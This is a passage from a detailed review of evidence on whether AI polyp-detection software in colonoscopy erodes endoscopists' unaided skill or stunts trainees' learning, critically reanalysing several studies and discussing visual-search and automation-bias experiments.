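where $a$ is the standard and $r$ is the doctor's actual rate. With a rate of 40%, the score falls by 7.5 over 50 colonoscopies.

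The chart also has two limits. Performance counts as acceptable once the line falls below the lower limit and as unacceptable once it rises above the upper one. Between the two, the result is inconclusive. Misawa and colleagues checked the score in blocks of 50 consecutive colonoscopies, separately for doctors whose ADR before CADe had been at least 25% ("high detectors") and for those with a lower ADR ("low detectors").

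In unaided colonoscopies, the line for high detectors fell below the acceptable limit, which the researchers interpret as faster learning. The line for low detectors stayed between the limits and showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unaided detection did not decline after CADe was introduced.

A CUSUM chart can miss a decline because it compares doctors with a fixed standard, not with their own past. If the doctor in the example dropped from 40% to 34%, a loss as large as the Polish one, her score would still fall by 4.5 over 50 colonoscopies. The line would be less steep, but her performance would still count as acceptable. A stricter standard would make the chart more sensitive. However, Okumura and colleagues found that the high detectors' curves accelerated, which is evidence against a slow loss during the three years.

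This is weaker evidence against a loss of skill that was offset by practice. Doctors may get better over three years whether or not they use AI. If experience added two points a year to their ADR while CADe took away six in total, their unaided rate would be the same at the end as at the start. Pedersen and colleagues raise this objection. Answering it would require a comparison group of similar doctors who had never used CADe.

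In Poland, the fall appeared within about three months. If the same had happened in Yokohama, unaided detection would have dropped near the beginning and then stayed level, so the trend over the following years would not show the loss. Comparing the unaided 32.4% with the same doctors' rate before CADe would be a better test.

However, regression to the mean strengthens the study's result. The researchers identified the high detectors by their earlier ADR, so the group's ADR should have fallen slightly even without AI, but it stayed level.

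The study involved 53 endoscopists, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), so the matched data average about 44 unaided colonoscopies per doctor over three years, fewer than one block of 50. The charts describe two groups of doctors and can't show whether a few individuals got worse.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study "the first robust evidence" that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists. That is too strong a claim for a study at one hospital with no unexposed comparison group. The editorial also notes that the research team included developers of the software. It wrongly says that in the Polish study ADR fell after CADe was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors. The Polish centres were still using CADe, and all 19 doctors were experienced.

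### A dispute about the larger lesions

In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that in the Japanese study, the group without CADe had significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and over, more high-grade adenomas (those with severely abnormal cells) and more invasive cancers. They suggest that CADe distracts doctors with trivial growths. This harm would occur while the AI is switched on, so it is a different problem from deskilling.

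The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, and 31 invasive cancers without CADe and 16 with it. The letter and the reply treat both differences as highly significant, but the percentages they quote (4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, for example) fit denominators of roughly 1,700 and 2,400 lesions, not the 2,356 patients in each group. Because CADe finds many extra small growths, the dangerous ones make up a smaller share of the total even if doctors find just as many of them.

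The two groups had the same number of patients, so the raw counts are easier to compare. The numbers of high-grade adenomas hardly differ. The numbers of cancers still do, but with a p-value of about 0.04 rather than the published 0.001. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and the Japanese team argues that doctors would be unlikely to need CADe to see growths of that size. They think the two groups probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

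If so, the same hidden difference could have affected the unaided ADR. More high-risk patients in the rooms without CADe would have helped keep that rate from falling. The Japanese team also accepts that the direct effect of CADe is hard to separate from any skill the doctors carried over from using it, because every doctor did both kinds of examination throughout.

### A rise with part-time use in Australia

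Detection improved at a Melbourne hospital even though some doctors used CADe only part of the time. *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) compared the six months before and after the hospital installed ENDO-AID, the system from the Polish study, in July 2023. Among the four endoscopists who used it in at least half of their procedures but not all, ADR rose from 29.0% (of 393 colonoscopies) to 41.9% (of 105).

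This shows that a department can gain overall from software its doctors don't always use, but not what happened to the doctors' unaided detection, because Rao and colleagues pooled the examinations with and without CADe. They also had no log of when the software was on, and relied on the endoscopy nurses' memory of its use to group the doctors.

The overall ADR can rise even if the unaided ADR falls. Suppose the four doctors used CADe in three-quarters of their later colonoscopies, and their unaided ADR had dropped by six points to 23%. If their ADR with CADe was 48%, their overall ADR would still be about 41.9%. Randomised trials seldom find a gain that large, so this scenario is unlikely, but the pooled figures can't rule it out.

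The rise may be partly due to changes in the patients and the workload. Across the whole study, the later patients were about four years older, and these four doctors did about a quarter as many eligible colonoscopies as before. When Rao and colleagues left out diagnostic examinations, the group's ADR went from 47.0% to 50.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two doctors who always used CADe had an ADR of 64.2% before and 58.1% after, which was not a significant change either.

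### How the designs compare

| Study | When the doctors worked unaided | Measure | Experience | Length | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | On days without AI, while AI ran on other days | ADR, adenomas of any size | 19 doctors, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | About 3 months before and 3 after | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway, experienced group | After the removal of CADe | PDR-5, polyps of 5 mm or more | 6 doctors, each with over 1,000 colonoscopies | Three phases, with the average examination in the last about 10 months later than in the first | 28.3% to 27.2% |
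| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | In rooms without CADe, while other rooms had it | ADR, followed on a CUSUM chart | 53 doctors, no novices | 3 years | No decline on the chart |
| Rao and colleagues, Australia | Mixed with aided examinations | ADR | 7 doctors | 6 months before and 6 after | Not measured separately |

The Norwegian trial is the only one of the four studies in which doctors worked unaided both before they had CADe and after they lost it. The Polish and Japanese studies are closer to practice in many departments, where AI is available in some rooms or on some days.

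### Can the results all be right?

The difference between the Polish and Norwegian results could be due to chance. The Polish fall of 6.0 points was 4.9 points larger than the Norwegian fall of 1.1, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.0. If the true change were the same in both countries, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in ten. If we ignore the difference between ADR and PDR-5, a true loss of about two to five points would fit both confidence intervals. The results would also fit a small loss, or none, if some of the changes in patients exaggerated the Polish fall.

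The same change in behaviour could also lower one measure and leave the other unchanged. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, doctors used to find adenomas in 28, and in 12 of those the only growth was smaller than 5 mm. If the doctors begin to miss the growths in 6 of those 12 patients and nothing else, ADR drops from 28% to 22%, while PDR-5 stays at 16%. The unchanged rate of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with a loss of this kind.

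The Norwegian data could test this explanation. The researchers used PDR-5 because the registry already had it, but the clinics sent the polyps to pathologists as usual. Linking the pathologists' results to the same colonoscopies would give an ADR for each phase.

Pedersen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A habit of waiting for the AI's box might carry over to the next day's unaided examinations but fade after a few weeks without AI. In the experienced Norwegian group, the average examination after CADe was removed came about four months later than the average one with it. A habit that lasted two weeks would have affected only a small part of the final phase, so averaging over the whole phase would have hidden it. Comparing each doctor's first 20 or 30 colonoscopies after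 removal with the later ones would be a simple test, although the samples would be small.

Neither explanation accounts for the Japanese result, because Okumura and colleagues counted adenomas of all sizes and their doctors kept using CADe in other rooms throughout. The Japanese doctors may have lost skill early and then stopped losing it, ordinary learning may have hidden the loss, or they may have responded to the software differently from the Polish doctors. Each of these is possible but adds an assumption. A simpler explanation is that the effect on experienced doctors is usually smaller than six points.

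### Have randomised trials tested this?

Budzyń and colleagues ended their paper by calling for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Searches up to autumn 2026 found no completed trial in any specialty that randomly assigned experienced clinicians to a period with or without AI and tested their unaided performance before and after it. The searches may have missed one.

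Many studies compare the same clinicians with and without AI, but most can't detect a loss of skill because of the order of the sessions. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists in Arkansas each read 100 heart ultrasounds unaided and then another 100 with AI. They did no unaided reading after that, so the study could not have detected a lasting effect on their unaided performance.

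*AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* has the opposite gap, because it did not test physicians unaided before they used the AI. They worked through 30 brain scans with AI, then through the same scans unaided after a three-week break. Thirty scans would also be very little exposure to AI for long-standing habits to change.

A surgical training experiment came closer, because it tested people without the AI and had a control group. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, software showed participants the path an expert's instruments would take while they practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds on a laboratory model. The guided group outperformed the control group in three test sessions without guidance, and was ahead on six key measures in the last one. The software demonstrated a movement that participants then had to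 make themselves, whereas CADe does part of the searching for the doctor. Participants were also learning a new skill, so the experiment can't show whether doctors with decades of practice lose a skill they already have.

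## Do trainees who learn with AI detect less without it?

No trainees took part in the Polish study, although people often cite the decline it found as evidence that AI harms doctors in training. Its 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Their results may show that experts can lose a skill, but they don't show whether a beginner who has always had the software would acquire it.

Most studies of trainees have measured how many adenomas they find while the AI is on, and randomised trials show a gain of about seven percentage points. Very few have then tested trainees without the AI. The main evidence comes from three AI-trained doctors in Kraków and seven early-career doctors in Norway. It shows no clear harm but is too limited to rule it out.

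### Detection while the AI is on

In Hong Kong, Lau and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of ENDO-AID, the system from the Polish study, with 22 trainees who had each done fewer than 500 procedures. The trainees found adenomas in 57.5% of 386 patients with the software and 44.5% of 380 patients without it. Ho and colleagues, whose group ran the trial, reported a relative increase of 41% overall, 58% among trainees who had done fewer than 200 procedures, and 36% among those who had done 200 to 500. The raw rates give an overall increase of 29%, so the higher figures probably come from a statistical adjustment.

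*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled this trial with four others, covering 3,158 patients in total. On average, CADe raised ADR by 6.9 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0), or one extra patient with a detected adenoma for every 15 examinations. The table gives the pooled results as risk ratios, where 1.17 means a 17% relative increase.

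| Outcome | Without CADe | With CADe | Risk ratio (95% interval) | 95% prediction interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma (ADR) | 38.2% | 46.2% | 1.17 (1.07–1.29) | 0.95–1.46 | Moderate |
| At least one adenoma in the right colon | 25.3% | 35.5% | 1.31 (1.14–1.50) | 0.86–1.97 | Low |
| At least one polyp of any kind | 56.5% | 66.5% | 1.16 (1.08–1.25) | 0.97–1.39 | Low |
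| At least one advanced adenoma | 9.3% | 9.0% | 0.97 (0.73–1.29) | 0.52–1.81 | Very low |

The confidence interval describes the average effect across trials like these, while the prediction interval describes the true effect a new trial in a similar setting might have, allowing for differences between hospitals, trainees and software. For ADR, the prediction interval runs from a 5% relative fall to a 46% relative rise, so a training programme can't be sure of a benefit.

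Much of that width comes from having only five trials. The calculation multiplies the estimated spread by about 2.8, instead of the 1.96 used when there are many trials. With 1.96, the lower end would be almost exactly 1. The width therefore mostly reflects how little is known about the differences between settings, rather than evidence that CADe has failed in some of them.

The certainty ratings follow GRADE, a standard scale from very low to high. Altal and colleagues lowered the rating for every outcome because the doctors knew whether the software was on and might have looked harder when it was. They lowered it further for the two rarer outcomes because there was too little data.

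Four of the trials tested doctors in formal training, ranging from Chinese novices who had done 20 supervised colonoscopies to American doctors in their third year of specialist training. The fifth tested ten qualified endoscopists in Italy and Switzerland who had each done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without that trial, the risk ratio for ADR is 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33). The abstract describes this analysis as planned in advance, but the methods section lists it among those the researchers added after peer review.

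The pooled result also overstates the precision of the American trial, which assigned CADe by room and day rather than by patient. Its 16 trainees had an ADR of 40.5% with CADe and 35.0% without it, and the trial's interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 15.3. The meta-analysis gives a considerably narrower interval for the same trial, which suggests that Altal and colleagues treated the patients as independent. Correcting this would probably not overturn the average gain, because the gain stays statistically significant when any one trial is left out.

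The Chinese trial is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its software also warned novices when they were withdrawing the tube too fast or had not exposed enough of the bowel wall. Novices using it missed 19% of adenomas, compared with 44% for novices without AI and 27% for experts without AI. These warnings may have contributed much of the improvement, and most CADe products don't give them.

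With CADe, trainees may mainly be finding more small growths. They found advanced adenomas about equally often with and without it, but the three trials included only 172 patients who had one, too few to rule out a useful gain or a loss. In Hong Kong, the non-neoplastic resection rate, a measure of how often harmless tissue is removed, was 52.1% with CADe and 35.0% without it. Some trainees may have been removing whatever the software marked, or they may have been right to be cautious about growths they couldn't yet identify. A supervisor was on site or next door, so these results are limited evidence about trainees working alone.

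At an Austrian hospital, trainees using AI seemed to detect adenomas about as often as experts using it. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, report an ADR of 42.9% for seven trainees using CADe and 39.8% for experts using it. Trainees at the same hospital had an ADR of 21.5% in 2017 and 2018, before it had the software. This doubling is much larger than the increase found in the randomised trials. It is based on about 50 trainee examinations and a comparison with earlier years, when the hospital recorded the reasons for examination differently.

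Bernhofer and colleagues suggest that AI could allow early training without constant direct supervision. But if the software brings everyone to about the same ADR, a supervisor who looks only at aided results can't tell which trainees have learned to spot adenomas without it.

Training may also be the best time to learn to detect adenomas. Altal and colleagues cite a tandem study in which trainees' miss rate fell below 25% only after about 450 procedures. They also cite a Dutch study in which ADR during training predicted ADR afterwards, with little improvement once training had ended. A trainee who is poor at detecting adenomas when they qualify may therefore remain so. None of the five randomised trials included a period without AI to test what the trainees had learned.

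### Six young doctors in Kraków

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing never-skilling. It compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with ENDO-AID with three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked back at the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI after training.

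The AI-trained doctors found at least one adenoma in 35.5% of their 3,000 patients, compared with 30.3% for the conventionally trained doctors. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat or low growths, in more patients (12.5% against 7.1%), and took about 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the tube. The two groups detected advanced adenomas at similar rates (5.1% and 4.6%), but 27% of the data on advanced adenomas were missing.

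This is the opposite of what never-skilling predicts. The patients in the two groups were similar in age, sex, bowel preparation and reasons for the examination, and the comparison covered all six doctors at the same career stage. A thousand examinations per doctor is also long enough for a short-lived effect of the training to fade.

The published interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes the result look much more certain than it is. It measures how precisely the study estimated these six doctors' detection rates, not how precisely it compared the two training methods, each of which was used by only three doctors.

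Some doctors find more adenomas than others however they trained. Orzeszko and colleagues themselves cite the Dutch study, in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. Suppose that the true rates of newly trained doctors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which fits that range. The standard error of the difference between two groups of three, in points, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 5^2}{3} + \frac{35.5 \times 64.5}{3000} + \frac{30.3 \times 69.7}{3000}} \approx \sqrt{16.7 + 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 4.3.$$

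The 16.7 comes from differences between doctors, and the two small terms come from chance differences between patients. The published interval uses only the small terms. With all three, the interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 14, so AI training might have helped a lot, done nothing or done some harm.

Adding another 6,000 patients without adding doctors would reduce the standard error only from 4.3 to 4.2, whereas adding another six doctors with 1,000 patients each would reduce it to 3.0.

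The same problem does not depend on any assumption about the spread. Six doctors can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, a random division would produce that result one time in 20.

The doctors also weren't assigned to the two groups at random. Orzeszko and colleagues say the doctors had several mentors and their training may have varied. They cite research in which trainees with high-performing supervisors found more adenomas, so a single good mentor could account for much of the gap. They had no record of the doctors' ADRs during training, which might have shown whether the two groups differed from the start.

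The researchers excluded any post-training examinations that used CADe, so the doctors apparently still had access to it. If they turned it on for some kinds of patient and off for others, the remaining examinations may not represent their ordinary work.

### Seven early-career doctors in Norway

The Norwegian trial that tested doctors before, during and after CADe included seven who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. These seven found a polyp of 5 mm or more (PDR-5) in 31.9% of patients before they had CADe, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after the clinics removed it.

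The gain with CADe looks real, because all seven doctors' rates went up. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, as the table shows, so the later figures are only weak evidence that they kept more than half of the gain.

| Doctor | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22/96 (22.9%) | 28/100 (28.0%) | 3/17 (17.6%) |
| B | 48/104 (46.2%) | 53/107 (49.5%) | 35/94 (37.2%) |
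| C | 38/106 (35.8%) | 48/101 (47.5%) | 50/112 (44.6%) |
| D | 20/91 (22.0%) | 16/69 (23.2%) | 3/25 (12.0%) |
| E | 30/98 (30.6%) | 30/92 (32.6%) | 25/82 (30.5%) |
| F | 26/71 (36.6%) | 47/100 (47.0%) | 53/132 (40.2%) |
| G | 32/112 (28.6%) | 35/82 (42.7%) | 4/14 (28.6%) |

The group's PDR-5 rose from 31.9% to 36.3% almost entirely because the mix of doctors doing the examinations changed. Doctors A, D and G, who started with the three lowest detection rates, did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, so the final average mostly reflects the other four. If every doctor had kept the same detection rate as before CADe, the group's PDR-5 in the last phase would still have been 35.8%.

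Pedersen and colleagues' regression model allows for this by giving each doctor a separate baseline. The odds ratio for after versus before is 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.34. For a group that started at 31.9%, that interval ranges from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of nearly seven.

That odds ratio does not adjust for changes in the patients. In the last phase, their median age was 61, up from 56, and 15% had inflammatory bowel disease, down from 26%. Older patients have more polyps, and in this trial the doctors found polyps less often in patients with inflammatory bowel disease. If the detection rate for each reason for examination had stayed at its average, the change in the mix of patients would have raised the overall rate by about three percentage points with no change in skill.

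The model may already account for some of that rise, because doctors A, D and G may have seen more of the patients with bowel disease. But if the other four doctors' patients also changed, the odds ratio of 1.03 could hide a small loss.

The trial also had no group of similar doctors who never used CADe, so it is hard to know how these doctors' ADR would have changed without it. Examinations in the last phase took place on average 17 months after those in the first, and doctors early in their careers might be expected to improve in that time. If so, an unchanged ADR would suggest lost learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' ADR stayed level after the first 300 colonoscopies, which would make an unchanged ADR normal.

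The Norwegian doctors also did not learn colonoscopy with AI from the start, since each had done at least 100 examinations before the trial began. Their results are better evidence on whether CADe disrupts a skill that is still developing than on whether a beginner can develop it with the software always on.

### The case that trainees may never learn

Medical educators have warned of never-skilling mainly in connection with software other than endoscopy AI. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, mainly covers large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that produce fluent answers to questions. It distinguishes never-skilling from mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up wrong habits from the AI's errors or biases.

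They accept that handing a routine task to a machine can free a learner's working memory for something harder. They worry about handing over the hard part, such as working out a diagnosis, because students learn by doing it. If students hand that over, medicine could produce doctors who are efficient but less able to solve problems on their own or to judge whether an answer is right.

Gaps in trainees' skills are more serious when they have to supervise an AI, because a doctor needs knowledge to see when its output is wrong, and a student who has always relied on the AI may never have acquired that knowledge. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. The study does not show that using AI made the students worse at catching errors.

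According to Developments Today's *Why the warning is gaining urgency*, a Perspective in *Nature Medicine* argues that depending heavily on AI in the earliest stages of training could prevent students from ever developing basic clinical reasoning.

Altal and colleagues suggest that trainees who learn to withdraw the colonoscope with software marking possible polyps may pay less attention to subtle changes in the bowel wall, scan the picture less systematically, and get less practice at deciding whether a fleeting irregularity deserves a second look. They present this as a hypothesis to test, not an observed effect.

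The analogy with language models is limited, because a chatbot can give a student a complete diagnosis with reasons, while CADe only draws a box around a possible polyp. The trainee still has to steer the endoscope, clean and expose the bowel wall, decide what the growth is and remove it. If CADe prevents trainees from developing any skill, it is most likely the skill of recognizing polyps that are already on the screen.

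### The case that alerts teach

Orzeszko and colleagues argue that CADe can act like a good mentor. When an experienced supervisor points out a flat adenoma, the trainee learns what flat adenomas look like. CADe can also point them out, and it can do so in every examination, including when the supervisor is looking elsewhere.

They think even false alarms could be useful, because the trainee has to stop and check each bubble or fold the software marks, and hundreds of such checks might build a habit of slow, careful inspection. They think this habit explains why the AI-trained doctors in Kraków took longer to withdraw the tube and found more adenomas after the software was gone. The withdrawal times support this only weakly, because 38% of the times were missing.

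In the Kraków results, the AI-trained doctors had a clear advantage in detecting sessile lesions, which the paper also labels serrated lesions. They probably did not learn to recognise these lesions from CADe's boxes, because CADe does less well with serrated lesions than with adenomas. Slower inspection could explain the advantage, as could a mentor with a particular interest in these lesions.

The comparison with a mentor also overlooks timing, which is part of what makes feedback useful. A good supervisor can wait to see whether the trainee notices a polyp before pointing it out. CADe marks a polyp as soon as it detects one, often before the trainee has had a chance to find it. The trainee sees plenty of examples but gets little practice at searching without help. Trials of aided performance can't show whether the benefit of the examples outweighs the lost practice.

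Altal and colleagues point to simulators as a precedent. Researchers judged virtual-reality training in endoscopy by whether trainees did better with real patients afterwards. Improvement limited to the simulator would have been of little use, but a systematic review found that trainees did do better with patients.

### An experiment with programmers

An experiment outside medicine did test learners without AI after they had learned with it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. They let a randomly chosen half use an AI chat assistant. The other half had only web search and the library's documentation, according to Engineer's Codex, a programming blog. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

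The developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, the AI company that sponsored the research. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation and would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.010). It was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The AI group was slightly faster, but that difference was not statistically significant.

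This experiment had far fewer observations than the Kraków study, but it had 26 learners in each group instead of three. Because the AI was assigned at random, differences in talent or teaching are unlikely to explain the gap.

How the developers used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, three of which preserved learning. Developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so this part of the result is not randomised, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, points out. Those who were keener to understand the library may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

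The same overview describes a supervised trial of 211 participants by Contractor and Reyes (2026) that found the opposite overall. Access to an AI assistant raised participants' scores on later unaided tests by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained after a week. Those who had used the AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it. AI can therefore help or hinder learning, and the effect may depend on what the learner hands over to it.

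A trainee has little choice about how to use CADe. They can't ask it why it marked an area, and unless they turn it off, it does some of the detection in every examination, much as an AI assistant can write code for a developer. But the trainee still has to judge every area it marks, whereas a developer can paste in working code without reading it.

The differences in task and timescale matter just as much. Shen and Tamkin measured what people understood after a single short session with a new software library. Learning to recognise adenomas takes hundreds of examinations over several years, with a supervisor nearby and pathology results on whatever the trainee removes. A poor score would be worrying if it persisted through all that practice, but Shen and Tamkin did not follow the developers long enough to find out.

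## Why might an on-screen alert weaken unaided detection?

Romańczyk suspects that doctors subconsciously wait for the AI's green box. This is one of several habits or losses of skill that could lower detection without AI, and the remedy depends on the cause. A doctor who no longer recognises a flat adenoma needs retraining, while one who still recognises it but has stopped looking at the edges of the screen may need only a reminder.

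### Five possible causes

A doctor who feels that software is checking the screen may withdraw the tube faster and spend less time looking behind folds. This would be a mistake even with the AI on, because CADe can't mark a polyp the camera never shows. If the habit carried over to days without AI, more polyps would stay out of view.

A doctor can also miss a visible polyp by not looking at it. CADe analyzes the whole image at once, so a doctor who works with it may scan less widely. Or the doctor may look straight at a polyp and mistake it for a fold. This decline in recognition is closest to what people usually mean by losing a skill.

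A doctor with a stricter threshold notices something odd but doesn't think it suspicious enough to stop for. Someone who has learned to feel reassured when no box appears might still feel reassured when the software is off and no box could appear. Finally, the doctor may try less hard on days without AI. This would partly act through the other causes, since a less motivated doctor would probably withdraw the scope faster and scan less.

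| Cause | What should change on days without AI | What should stay the same | Loss of skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful exposure of the bowel wall | Faster withdrawal, less of the wall on video | Scores on standard video clips | Mostly a change of habit |
| Narrower visual search | Less gaze at the edges of the screen, more misses there | Withdrawal time | Partly, because experts learn how to scan |
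| Poorer recognition | More misses among polyps the doctor looked at | Withdrawal time and gaze | Yes |
| Stricter threshold | Fewer adenomas removed, but less harmless tissue too | Ability to tell polyps from normal tissue | No |
| Lower effort | Less thorough work when nobody is checking | Scores on a test the doctor takes seriously | No |

### Why the detection rate cannot separate them

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between how well someone can tell polyps from normal tissue and how readily they decide that something is a polyp. Suppose that everything on the screen gives the endoscopist some impression of being a polyp. Polyps give a stronger impression on average, but some normal tissue gives a stronger impression than some polyps. The endoscopist acts when the impression passes a threshold. Acting on a polyp is a hit,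 and acting on normal tissue is a false alarm.

If both kinds of impression follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A higher $d'$ (sensitivity) means that the person tells polyps from normal tissue better, wherever they put the threshold.

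A reader with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a $d'$ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. If her hit rate later falls to 70%, either of the changes below could explain the drop.

| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| After, with a stricter threshold | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 |
| After, with lost sensitivity | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |

An endoscopist's unaided detection might weaken because her threshold has become stricter: she can still tell polyps from normal tissue as well as before, but she needs more evidence before she identifies something as a polyp. She might also have lost sensitivity, meaning that polyps and normal tissue have started to look more alike to her.

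A fall in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) doesn't show whether an endoscopist's eyes, her judgement or her exposure of the bowel lining has changed. Suppose 40 of her 100 patients have one adenoma each. If all 40 adenomas come into view and she finds 80% of them, her ADR is 32%. If a change in her eyes or her judgement means she finds only 70%, her ADR falls to 28%. It would also fall to 28% if she still found 80% of the adenomas that came into view, but less careful exposure kept five of the 40 off the screen.

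The adenoma detection rate (ADR) doesn't count false alarms, but pathology records show those in which the doctor removed harmless tissue. If the same patients have 200 harmless bumps that could pass for polyps, a doctor with a false-alarm rate of 10% removes 20 of them, and at 5.5% she removes 11. A fall in both ADR and the removal of harmless tissue would suggest a stricter threshold for calling something a polyp. The records miss some false alarms, because a doctor who stops, washes a bump and correctly leaves it alone sends nothing to the laboratory.

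### Where endoscopists look

The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* describes an experiment in which Lami and colleagues recorded the gaze of 18 endoscopists during two minutes of withdrawal. Those who looked more at the outer part of the picture had higher polyp detection rates. They may have been better endoscopists in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that looking at the edges improves detection.

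A randomised trial of gaze guidance gives better evidence. A tracker on the monitor followed the endoscopist's eyes across a grid of 25 segments, with the 16 outer ones as the target area. The American Gastroenterological Association's summary, *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, reports an ADR of 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without it. Observation time was about the same (8.4 and 8 minutes). The endoscopists knew when they had guidance and may have tried harder. Detection of advanced adenomas was also similar in the two groups. Still, the 14-point gap is more than twice the Polish fall, so a change in where doctors look could have a large enough effect to explain that fall.

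CADe seems to change where people look, at least while it is on. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 colonoscopy clips to 21 people in Germany, 10 of them novices. Seventeen clips contained one polyp each, and the other 12 contained only false alarms from the software. Everyone watched the clips twice, three weeks apart, once with the boxes from GI Genius and once without. They wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

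| Median result | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Normal tissue mistaken for a polyp | 4 cases | 6 cases |
| Reaction time | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| Eye travel, all clips | 248.86 cm | 232.68 cm |
| Eye travel, clips with no polyp | 368.95 cm | 329.76 cm |

Participants' eyes travelled 6.5% less with CADe, and 10.6% less in clips without a polyp. Troya and colleagues think participants were probably waiting for a box to appear. The fall was larger among experienced participants (8%) than among novices (3%), which is some evidence that long experience doesn't protect against the habit.

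The shorter eye movements didn't visibly reduce detection, but a score of 16 out of 17 is nearly perfect, so the clips were too easy to reveal much of a drop. Participants also couldn't steer the endoscope, so the experiment isolated visual search but didn't test how well they exposed the bowel wall. It also provides little evidence about what happens after the AI is switched off. The researchers compared reaction times in the two sessions and concluded that three weeks was enough to remove any effect of the first, but 29 short clips provide very little exposure.

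Looking at less of the image can also be efficient. Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. With AI, the radiologists spent more of their attention on suspicious areas and their accuracy improved, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. This efficiency depends on the AI's marks. A doctor who kept the narrower search after losing them would still look at less of the image, but without help finding the suspicious areas.

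In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) studied how people search images before seeing a computer's marks. One of the researchers was Johan Hulleman, who later questioned the Polish result on NPR. The team asked 52 people to search 100 artificial images for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of breast cancer. In one condition, participants searched unaided and then saw the computer's marks. In the other, they knew they would see no marks.

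Participants covered less of the image in their first search when they expected marks afterwards (p < 0.001). This is close to Romańczyk's explanation, because the screen had no marks during that search. But they found the targets that the computer failed to mark about as often as they found the same targets without computer help (p = 0.38), so searching less thoroughly caused no detectable loss.

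None of the participants were expert mammogram readers, so they had no established habits to lose. They also knew that help was coming within moments, whereas an endoscopist on a day without AI would normally know that it wasn't. The experiment could explain the Polish result only if the habit of searching less continued after people stopped expecting help, which Du-Crow and colleagues did not test.

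### When the AI is wrong or shows nothing

Experiments on automation bias test whether readers change their decisions to fit what the AI shows them. In the best-known one, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

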